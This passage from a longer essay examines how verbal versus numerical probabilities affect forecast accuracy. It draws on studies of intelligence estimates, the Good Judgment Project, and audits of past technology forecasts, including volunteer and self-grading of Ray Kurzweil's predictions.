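The second term is the amount added to the expected score when the reader believes something other than the true chance. If the true chance is 95% and the reader believes 70%, the expected score rises from 0.0475 to 0.11. In this case, a reader who misunderstands an excellent forecast does more than twice as badly as one who understands it.

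In the same study, printing numbers next to the words doubled the share of people who interpreted the most extreme terms as the IPCC intended. At an IPCC meeting in Oslo (IPCC 2016), Budescu proposed also letting authors give a narrower range than the default. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, they could write "likely (65–75%)" when the evidence justified it.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

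Even if every reader knew the official meanings, a short list of words would force forecasters to round their probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this rounding loses, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They analysed 888,328 forecasts, all given as percentages, that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The 380 yes-or-no questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

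The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories and replaced each forecast with the middle of its category. They did this in four ways:

- Two categories represented phrases such as "we believe", which suggest only that something is more likely than not.
- Three categories represented low, moderate and high confidence. Any forecast from 67% to 100%, for example, became 83.3%.
- Seven equal categories represented a list of words from the US National Intelligence Council.
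- Seven unequal categories represented the official list of 2015, which has narrower categories near 0 and 100% and wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely".

They then calculated how much worse the average Brier score became on each question. The table gives the mean increase over all questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Official list of 2015 |
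|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained groups | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Rounding hurt them most because they often gave probabilities close to 0 or 100% and were right. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that happens scores 0.0001. If rounding to "we believe" changes the 99% to 75%, the score becomes 0.0625, which is 625 times as bad. A few questions like this can raise the mean greatly, so the medians probably describe a typical question better.

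Friedman and colleagues conclude that rounding forecasts consistently makes them less accurate, even with the official list of seven phrases. They are right, but with that list the loss is under 1% for most people. The case against using "we believe" and "high confidence" is much stronger than the case against using a well-designed list like this one.

However, the calculation depends on readers translating every phrase into the middle of its official range, and Budescu and colleagues found that they don't. With seven equal categories, rounding moves a forecast by about 7 percentage points at most, which adds about 0.005 to a well-calibrated forecaster's expected score. If a reader takes a phrase meant as 95% to mean 70%, the expected score rises by 0.0625, about twelve times as much. Misunderstood words may therefore reduce accuracy far more than rounding does.

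The study rounded numerical forecasts rather than comparing people who forecast in words with people who forecast in numbers. Such a comparison would be difficult to score, because nobody could tell whether a forecaster who wrote "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%. Rounding avoids this problem, but it can't show whether people think differently when they have to choose a number.

### Why forecasters prefer words

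Kent called the colleagues who resisted his table "poets". One of them complained that he was using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The National Intelligence Council similarly argued in 2007 that numbers would "imply more rigor than we intend".

The tournament data can test this argument. If the difference between 60% and 65% were meaningless, rounding would not make forecasts less accurate, and it might even help overconfident forecasters. For example, someone who gives 97% to events that happen 75% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.236, and rounding each of those forecasts to 75% would improve it to 0.188.

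Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal categories at which the typical loss was no longer statistically detectable. This number was above seven for 42% of the questions. The average superforecaster could use about 11 categories, each roughly 9 percentage points wide. So the extra precision was meaningful, although few people could justify distinguishing 62% from 63%. About three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of 5% anyway.

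The case for using words instead of numbers was stronger for ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities. When the researchers replaced every probability above 86% with the midpoint of that category, the median Brier score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%. Under a different scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median score improved by 7.5%. Superforecasters lost accuracy from the same rounding under both rules. A list of words whose highest term stands for less than 99% may therefore make ordinary forecasters more accurate and the best ones less accurate.

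Forecasters who aren't mathematically minded also seem to benefit from using numbers. Once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy, education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests barely predicted how finely people could divide the probability scale. Practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability were better predictors. Part of the apparent effect of practice is statistical, because small losses in accuracy are easier to detect for people who made more forecasts. The results for training and teamwork are more convincing because the tournament assigned people to them at random.

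Forecasters also like vague words because such words let them say more about the event itself. Some told Lehner and colleagues that strict clarity would severely limit what they could say in their documents. One document predicted that the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "backing down", meaning that Iran would accept less than it wanted. A question about whether Iran would sign a certain document by a certain date might miss this important point.

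Kent thought that writers, including himself, looked for expressions that seemed definite but freed them from responsibility for the judgement. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "a fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. They base this on research into hindsight and didn't test it on their own forecasters. Hindsight could also have distorted Gray's recollection of "a fair chance", although the officers' private figure of 30% supports him.

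A number also gives a forecaster some protection after a single miss, since a 30% chance is consistent with either outcome. But when someone collects many forecasts, a judge can score the numbers, whereas he has to argue with the author about the words. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) says that many people in American intelligence resisted scientific measurement of their accuracy and preferred critical reviews of their analyses. They may have feared embarrassment, or they may have believed that scores miss what is valuable in an analysis.

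### Scoring forecasts that contain no numbers

Lehner and colleagues tried to score such documents anyway. They took nine forecasts from Stratfor and three from Jane's, two companies that sell analysis of world affairs, and two declassified American intelligence estimates. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers extract every unconditional forecast from the document and keep its wording, however vague. They add a time period if the document doesn't give one.
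2. Several people read the document and write down the probability that it seems to give each event, ignoring their own opinions. The researchers average the answers.
3. Other people, who haven't seen the document or the probabilities, investigate whether each event happened. They can answer that they don't know.
4. The researchers compare the average probabilities with the outcomes, as they would for any numerical forecast.

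For example, a January 2007 estimate stated that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for members of Iraq's former ruling party. Three readers interpreted this as a forecast with probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70%, for an average of 85%. Both investigators found that Syria had provided a safe haven, so the error was 15 percentage points.

The fourteen documents contained 237 forecasts. Readers agreed fairly well about which events a document presented as more likely, with a correlation of 0.70 between individual readers. They agreed less about how high the probabilities should be, with one reader averaging 71% and another 62%. When two investigators both judged whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. The researchers counted 115 events as having happened and 72 as not having happened, and left the other 50 out of the scoring.

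The documents were reasonably well calibrated. On average, the probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points. Of the 51 events with an inferred probability of around 90%, 41 (80%) happened. The published counts give a Brier score of about 0.20. Giving every event a 61% chance, the overall frequency, would have scored worse, at 0.24. The documents therefore contained some real information, and the comparison slightly understates this because nobody knew the overall frequency in advance.

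Forecast quality varied widely between documents. In Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Sudan, the events that didn't happen had an average probability of only 7.5%. In its forecast for Iran and Iraq that year, the average was 50% for events that didn't happen and 32% for events that did, so the document was misleading about which events to expect.

Lehner and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because authors choose what to write about, leaving out obvious events and mostly mentioning things they expect to happen. A perfectly calibrated author who published only forecasts of around 75% would seem unable to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, because forecasts of the unlikely ones were never published. The researchers therefore consider calibration a more trustworthy measure.

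### Doubts about the inferred scores

Readers who know how events turned out might unknowingly adjust their interpretation of a document. Lehner and colleagues compared the eleven documents that were already several years old when people read them with the three forecasts for 2011, which people read near the start of that year. Calibration was similar, and the newer forecasts distinguished better between what happened and what didn't, whereas hindsight would have favored the older ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the newer documents covered different events, so the comparison can't rule out hindsight in the older ones.

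It is also unclear whether the method scores the authors' forecasts or the readers' interpretations of them. The researchers didn't ask the authors what probabilities they had in mind. Instead, they compared their results with two studies in which political analysts had given numerical probabilities for other events, and found similar calibration. This makes the results plausible, but it doesn't show that the readers recovered the authors' beliefs. Kent's experience with his board suggests that a document with several authors may not even express a single belief. The scores are best understood as measuring what experienced readers would learn from a document.

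Readers may also learn things from a report that the inferred probabilities leave out. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, a later study, found that reading reports didn't make people more accurate on average. But when readers moved away from the view a report implied, they tended to move towards the truth, perhaps because the evidence in those reports was better than the conclusions.

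The most serious problem is deciding whether a vague event happened. The estimate on Iraq said that outside actors were not likely to be "a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability". The researchers split this into two forecasts and gave both an average probability of 83%. For each forecast, one investigator judged whether it had come true and the other didn't know. The forecast about violence was scored as wrong and the one about stability as right, so each result depended on one person's idea of a major driver.

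Lehner and colleagues tried to correct for mistaken verdicts. If investigators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, agreement 79% of the time implies that each is right about 88% of the time. Adjusting for this raised the observed frequency of events forecast at 90% from 80% to 84% and changed the overall results very little. But the correction assumes that every event has a true answer that investigators sometimes get wrong. If "major driver" has several reasonable meanings, two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake, and they can also agree because they share an interpretation.

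The method also requires a lot of work, even for fourteen short documents. A language model could in principle process thousands of documents, extracting the forecasts, inferring the probabilities and looking for evidence of the outcomes. The same precautions would apply, such as judging each outcome without seeing the forecast. A model trained on text from after the event would have the same hindsight problem as a reader who remembers the news. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's probabilities with those of people who read the document when it was new. Several copies of one model would be poor substitutes for independent investigators, because they would probably interpret a vague phrase in the same way and agree more often than people do.

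### Applying the results to distant forecasts

Forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were made, on average, only 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer periods within the tournament, but they say their data can't show how useful precision is for forecasts several years ahead. Using the official seven-word list for a forecast about 2050 might lose almost no useful information if nobody can distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% chance that far in advance. This doesn't necessarily apply to very small probabilities, because a 1% chance and a 10% chance can justify quite different precautions.

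The tournament's organisers also wrote every question precisely enough for a judge to settle it, so researchers can learn a lot from the data about vague probabilities but nothing about vaguely described events. Lehner and colleagues did include vaguely described events, but many of their documents covered only the year ahead, and they still left out 50 of the 237 forecasts.

Vagueness about the event can affect a forecast's score much more than rounding the probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will "transform medicine" by 2045, and two judges later disagree about whether it did. The judge who thinks it did will give the forecast a Brier score of 0.04, and the other will give it 0.64. Rounding the 80% to 75% would change either score by less than 0.08.

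## Audits of past long-range technology forecasts

Researchers can test long-range forecasting without waiting decades by scoring old forecasts whose target dates have passed. The best-known audits give very different results, with 14% of long-range forecasts succeeding in one and an average score of 76% in another. The auditors used very different scoring rules, so these percentages can't be compared directly.

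### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) asked a panel to grade the predictions for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy describes how eight experts independently rated each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to home receivers and pervasive business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use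 of nuclear explosives for mining.

This rule is stricter than it looks because it combines whether a forecast came true with how remarkable it was. If seven experts gave a forecast 2 and an eighth gave it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. It would pass if one of those seven had found it remarkable enough for a 1.

The scale had no mark for "too vague to judge", so vagueness appears in the results as disagreement among the experts. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". When the experts disagreed about a forecast, it needed several marks of 1 to pass, so the method tended to count vague forecasts as misses.

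About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggests that these technologies were easier to forecast because they were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. If so, the result is encouraging for forecasts that extend an existing trend in computing, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts of a break in the trend, such as a singularity.

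Kahn and Wiener also indicated their confidence, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. A second list contained 25 "less likely" innovations, which they considered even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the first hundred innovations a chance of more than 83%, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. If they gave every innovation 90% and 45 of them happened, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%. Kahn and Wiener said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but the odds they gave make this defence less convincing.

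### Marking forecasts by their dates

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports on a project for the US Defense Department that covered 300 forecasts, each giving a year for some event. A forecast succeeded if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

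Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons of more than 20 years as outliers. The long-range forecasts did worse even though the rule for judging success allowed them a larger error, 6 years on a twenty-year forecast compared with 1.5 years on a five-year one.

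Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than those made with qualitative ones. The methods differed in how forecasters arrived at the year they predicted, for example by extending a trend or by asking experts. Every forecast in the sample gave a year, so the result doesn't show that forecasts containing numbers are more accurate than forecasts in words.

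Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, extended the work in a 2012 report to the Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she found that quantitative trend methods were better than expert opinion at predicting when events would happen. She also warned against vague forecasts that lack dates, measures and testable events. Her advice helps make forecasts checkable, but it isn't evidence that the vague ones were wrong.

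Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger audit of forecasts for ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) started with 17 documents, including the 1964 RAND study, *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*. One only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts, on subjects that included population, energy and the economy as well as technology.

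Her team kept most of the vague forecasts. They wrote a dictionary that gave vague words fixed meanings, and rated how much interpretation each forecast needed on a scale from 1 to 5. They rejected only eight forecasts at this stage, for making causal claims or using words like "perhaps". The dictionary made the marking consistent, but the original forecasters might not have accepted its definitions.

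The team could determine the outcomes of 435 forecasts and used 423 in the statistical analysis. Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guesses. Qualitative and quantitative trend analysis both did better than expert opinion, so the advantage may come from following a trend rather than from using numbers. Economic forecasts were the least accurate.

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no difference in accuracy between horizons. The two results are compatible, because all the forecasts she assessed looked at least ten years ahead. She also allowed larger errors at longer horizons, so similar success rates at 10 and 25 years don't mean the forecasts missed by a similar number of years.

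### Precise forecasts that the rule marked wrong

Open Philanthropy describes serious problems that Muehlhauser found in the audit by Mullins's team. The team treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some strange verdicts.

A forecaster predicted in 1975 that in 1985 the deep-space communication stations at Goldstone, Madrid and Canberra would consist of two 64-metre antennas plus one 26-metre antenna. The team found that this was already true in 1972 and marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Their interpretation implies that the forecaster was predicting the first appearance of something that had already existed for three years. The forecast reads much more naturally as a description of the stations in 1985.

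The 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women would be employed in 1990 failed for a similar reason. Its horizon was twelve years, so the rule allowed an error of 3.6 years, but employment reached about the predicted level in 1985, roughly a year too early to count. The team judged the forecast by when employment reached that level, not by the percentage in 1990, which the forecast underestimated by only 3.3 points. They labeled the forecast "mostly realized", but this label had little effect on the main results.

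Both forecasts gave a precise outcome and year, but neither included a rule for how close a result had to be to count as correct. The auditors had to supply one decades later, and the same rule had to work for inventions, antennas and employment rates.

The rule also made some forecasts look better than they were. For example, a forecast that world population in 2000 would be below seven billion doesn't predict when an event will happen. Many forecasts like this received a timing error of zero and contributed to the finding that forecasters beat random guesses about dates. A forecaster could score well under this rule by predicting that little would change.

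### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked at forecasts of ground warfare in 2020. They searched works published from 1990 to 2000 and used five, one of which was a novel. They excluded statements that were too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", which left 81. They also removed caveats, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be.

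Ten senior army scientists scored the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built and successfully tested the system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. Each statement received at least four scores, and the average for all 81 statements was 0.76.

Two other ways of counting gave higher results, with 81% of the statements at least half true and 89% pointing to promising directions for research. The 89% figure is generous because a forecast could count as correct even if nobody had built what it described.

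Kott and Perconti say that the scientists agreed well. They give no statistic for this, but they publish some of the marks. For the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six scientists gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. For the forecast that "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor", six gave 0.5 and one gave 0. American forces were already flying the Osprey, a transport aircraft with tilting rotors, so the scientists may have been unsure whether a transport counts as a combat platform.

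When the scientists' marks differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging, and gave more weight to those who knew the field best. The final scores therefore don't show all of the disagreement. All ten scientists also worked for the US Army, and might have interpreted a vague military phrase the same way because they used it the same way at work.

Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. This resembles Albright's result for computers. However, part of the difference comes from how Kott and Perconti compiled the list. Weapons for use against visible targets had the lowest average, 0.50, but four of the nine statements in that category form two contradictory pairs, so at most one statement in each pair could be entirely true. For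 example, one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on the ground or in the air.

Kott and Perconti contrast their accuracy figure of 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the two audits treated early arrivals differently. If a forecast made in 2000 predicted a technology for 2020 and an army was using it by 2005, Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast as true. Fye and colleagues would mark it as wrong, because they would accept only dates between 2014 and 2026. One of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements was that "computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which is much more likely to come true early than late. Finding out how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the rules would require marking the same forecasts both ways.

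### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, describes an audit by Arb Research, a small research firm. He chose three mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he wanted forecasters who had thought carefully about developments resembling AI but weren't famous just because they had been right. By his reading of Arb's scores, about half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions came true, compared with closer to 35% of Heinlein's.

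Dan Luu, a software engineer, disputes this in a blog post. Arb sorted the predictions into "unambiguously right", "unambiguously wrong" and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last category out of his percentages. Luu agrees with leaving out ambiguous predictions but thinks near misses should count as wrong. For a writer with 10 predictions in each category, Karnofsky's method would give 50% correct, while Luu's would give 33% if all 10 in the last category were near misses.

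Luu also thinks many of the predictions marked as right were too vague to grade. One passage is a series of questions about computers in professional sport, such as whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable. Another prediction is only that something "may well" happen. A third is that the consequences of waste and pollution will become more apparent with time, but Luu refuses to count predictions that an existing trend will become somewhat stronger.

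He is right about the first two, since no outcome could have shown them wrong. The prediction about pollution seems different because it could have failed. It deserves some credit, though probably not much, since most people would have expected the same. Luu accepts that, even after his corrections, the three writers would still do much better than the futurists he graded himself.

For his own audit, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and counted a prediction as right only if it was true as written. By this standard, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a singularity, fell between them. Luu graded the predictions himself, and some scores depend heavily on a single judgment. Kaku's 3% comes from one prediction that received half credit, and full credit would have made it 6%.

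The table compares the audits.

| Audit | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Result | Unclear forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight experts | About 45% | Marked like the others |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | Up to 20 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Rated for interpretation needed |
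| Mullins | 423 of 769 | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | Every method beat random guesses | Mostly given fixed meanings |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Technology available by 2020 | Average mark of 0.76 | Dropped |
| Arb Research, as read by Karnofsky | Three writers' predictions | Mostly decades | "Unambiguously right" | About 50%, 50% and 35% | Dropped, with near misses |
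| Luu | Futurists' predictions | Varied | True as written | 3–10% for three futurists | Dropped |

### Forecasts and technologies that the audits miss

When auditors drop the forecasts they can't mark, their result describes only the ones that remain. Let $r$ be the share of marked forecasts that were right, and $u$ the share of all forecasts that nobody marked. The share that was right overall must then lie between

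$$r(1-u) \quad \text{and} \quad r(1-u) + u$$

Mullins left 346 of her 769 forecasts out of the analysis, so the unmarked share, $u$, is 0.45. If half of the marked forecasts had been right, the overall share of correct forecasts could have been anywhere from 27.5%, if every unmarked forecast was wrong, to 72.5%, if every unmarked forecast was right.

The true figure is probably far from either extreme, but it's hard to say which way the omission biases the result. Clear forecasts rule out more than vague ones, so they should fail more often, and an audit that keeps only the clear ones could make forecasters look worse than they were. But people who know a subject well may also write more clearly about it, in which case the audit would make forecasters as a whole look better than they were. In most cases, Mullins left a forecast out because her team lacked the time or information to check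 it, not because it was vague. This favours subjects with good official statistics, such as population, which also tend to change slowly and may be easier to forecast.

Audits also grade only the predictions people made, so they miss the technologies that nobody foresaw. Suppose that 60 new technologies mattered in the wars of 2020 and that forecasters in the 1990s had predicted 20 of them. They would have missed two-thirds, but an audit could still give their forecasts an average mark of 0.76. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and of the field. They consider failing to predict a technology just as serious as wrongly predicting one, since a country that overlooks an important weapon may be catastrophically surprised by an enemy that has it.

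Counting the technologies that forecasters failed to predict would require a list of technologies that did appear, and somebody would have to decide which were important enough to include. The people compiling the list should not see the forecasts first, because they may then remember predicted technologies more easily than unpredicted ones.

### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser had hoped that old forecasts would show how far Open Philanthropy could rely on new ones. Open Philanthropy gives his seven reasons for having learned so little:

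1. Many forecasts are too vague. One from 1964 said that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. This could mean a universal vaccine, a vaccine against several diseases, or the wide use of several ordinary vaccines.
2. Even when a forecast is precise, the facts can be hard to find. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but Mullins's team found figures only for other years.
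3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities.
4. There is usually no baseline, meaning a simple method or an uninformed guess to compare the forecasts with.
5. Forecasters had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever checked the results.
6. The studies weren't randomised experiments, so a method may have done well because better forecasters used it or because the questions were easier.
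7. It's unclear whether the results apply to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, which its staff write quickly, often in imprecise terms, and sometimes about events that have never happened before.

The last reason also applies to anyone who wants to use these audits to judge a prediction of a singularity. Some forecasts in the audits were about things that already existed and could be measured, such as employment or the world's population. Accurate forecasts of these would not show that people can forecast something unprecedented.

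### Results without a baseline

Without a baseline, the success rates in these audits don't show whether the forecasters had any skill, because each rate depends on how easy or bold the collected forecasts were.

A baseline is easy to construct for some forecasts. A 1980 forecast said that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 250 million too high. The population in 1950 had been about 2.5 billion. Assuming that the world would add as many people between 1975 and 2000 as it had in the previous 25 years would have given 5.7 billion, which is 400 million too low. Assuming the same percentage growth would have given 6.7 billion, which is 600 million too high. The forecast was more accurate than either baseline, which is some evidence of the forecasters' skill.

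Human hibernation had no past trend to extend, so nobody can construct a baseline for it that way. Muehlhauser suggests that a poll of experts from the time could have served as a baseline for *The Year 2000*, but no such poll exists. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a 45% success rate is good, because that depends on how bold or obvious the predictions were.

Kott and Perconti describe a small study that can at least be compared with a crude baseline. In 1981, researchers set out 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. A person tossing a coin for each scenario would do this well about 5% of the time. So the forecasters probably did better than chance, but somebody who read the newspapers might have done just as well.

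The psychologist Philip Tetlock used stronger comparisons in his study of political and economic forecasts. His questions had fixed sets of answers, so he knew how well random guessing would do, and he asked people about countries both inside and outside their field. In the results reprinted by Open Philanthropy, for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead, experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 14 points for people forecasting outside their field. The two groups were equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. An audit of the experts alone could have measured their accuracy correctly without showing that their expertise made no visible difference.

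### Whether precise forecasts come true more often

None of these audits shows that precise forecasts come true more often than vague ones. The closest result is from Fye and colleagues, who found an advantage for quantitative methods, but that concerns how people made their forecasts, not how they worded them. A direct comparison would be difficult because an auditor has to interpret a vague forecast before scoring it, and the score then applies to the auditor's more precise version rather than to the original.

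The audits support the more modest conclusion that precise wording makes forecasts easier to score consistently. Albright's experts disagreed most about the ambiguous items, and Mullins's team needed a dictionary. But forecasts also need a rule for scoring near misses, as the Canadian forecast shows.

Luu's post suggests that vague forecasts can seem more accurate than they are because it is much easier to make a vague prediction sound roughly right than to make a precise one that is correct. He couldn't score John Naisbitt's bestseller *Megatrends* because nearly all its predictions were too vague, but he thought its general picture of the future was closer to the truth than those of the other futurists.

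Luu's score for Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions about computing in 2004, depended on the grading standard. The predictions earned 4.5 points out of 9 (50%) as written, and 7 or 8 points (78–89%) when Luu gave credit for getting the general direction right. A judge can choose between these standards only when predictions are clear enough to fail, as Yegge's were, because a vague prediction can be marked only on its general direction.

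## Three published records that were graded: Kurzweil, Brooks and AI 2027

Audits that pool many authors don't show whether a particular forecaster is reliable, but three records about AI can be examined individually. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that most forecasts about AI and robots are far too early. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. All of these forecasters have graded their own predictions. Groups of volunteers have also graded Kurzweil's, so his record shows how much the result depends on who grades it.

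### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019 and later years up to 2099. In January 2010 a blogger, Michael Anissimov, listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. He classed 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together, the two groups made up 94% of his predictions.

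In October of that year Kurzweil (2010) published a full report on his own record, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He now counted 147 predictions for 2009, of which 115 were entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him 127 out of 147, or 86%. He had counted 39 fewer predictions in the same book in January, and had called only 3 of them partially correct. King (2011), in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics*, quotes the October totals with approval. Luu notes that others often repeat the 86% figure. One of them is Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

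In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, who led the 2014 paper on AI predictions, first marked ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He wanted other people to do the marking, so nine volunteers then worked through a list of 172 statements from the book, rating them 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false). One of them marked all 172. A second group, recruited through a website where volunteers earned points, marked the same list much more harshly.

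| Who marked | Year predicted | Statements | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 assessors in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

In Kurzweil's own grading, "right" includes "essentially correct" and "in between" means "partially correct". In the volunteers' grading, "right" includes "weakly true", "wrong" includes "weakly false", and "in between" means they couldn't decide.

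### How one book got such different scores

The lists divide the text differently, but this can explain only part of the gap. Suppose that Kurzweil's 147 predictions and the volunteers' 172 statements cover the same passages, and that all 25 extra statements were false. His 127 correct predictions would still be 74% of the total. Counting the 12 he called "essentially correct" as false would lower this to 67%. The first group of volunteers gave him 42%, or 54% if every "cannot decide" is counted as correct. So most of the disagreement must be about what individual sentences meant, or about what the world was like in 2009.

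Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions generously. He had written that displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes, and he counted this as correct because some such devices existed and he hadn't said they would be common. But he had said that translation software would be "commonly used" for phone calls between people who spoke different languages. He defended this prediction by pointing to smartphone apps that appeared at the end of 2009, though he allowed that one could quibble about the word "common".

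A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, sometimes Y, or Y at least once, in which case a single product in a shop is enough. The commenter added that misunderstandings would tend to lower Kurzweil's score, because a specific prediction is more likely to be false than true when misread. Volunteers might also not know about the newest products, while Kurzweil might think products are more widespread than they are. To help separate these explanations, the commenter suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many marks they changed.

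John Rennie makes a stronger accusation in IEEE Spectrum, where he says that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost unfalsifiable. His main example is Kurzweil's claim, in a February 2005 talk, that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. Kurzweil could say he meant that small devices would do many of a computer's jobs, which was true in 2010. But BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, so on this reading the prediction was already true when he made it.

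Rennie's example suggests that a judge who finds a reading on which a vague forecast came true should check whether that reading was already true on the day of the forecast. But Rennie's general accusation seems too harsh. In the first group, 59% of the marks were a plain "true" or "false", so the volunteers usually thought a sentence was clear enough to judge. Many of the loopholes appeared only when Kurzweil later explained why he had been right.

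Kurzweil's main defence is that critics pick out his few failures and ignore the rest. This is a fair reply to Anissimov's seven examples, but not to the volunteers who marked the whole list. He also complains about "myopic interpretations" of his words. Rennie answers that Kurzweil himself relies on exact wording when it helps him, as he did with the glasses.

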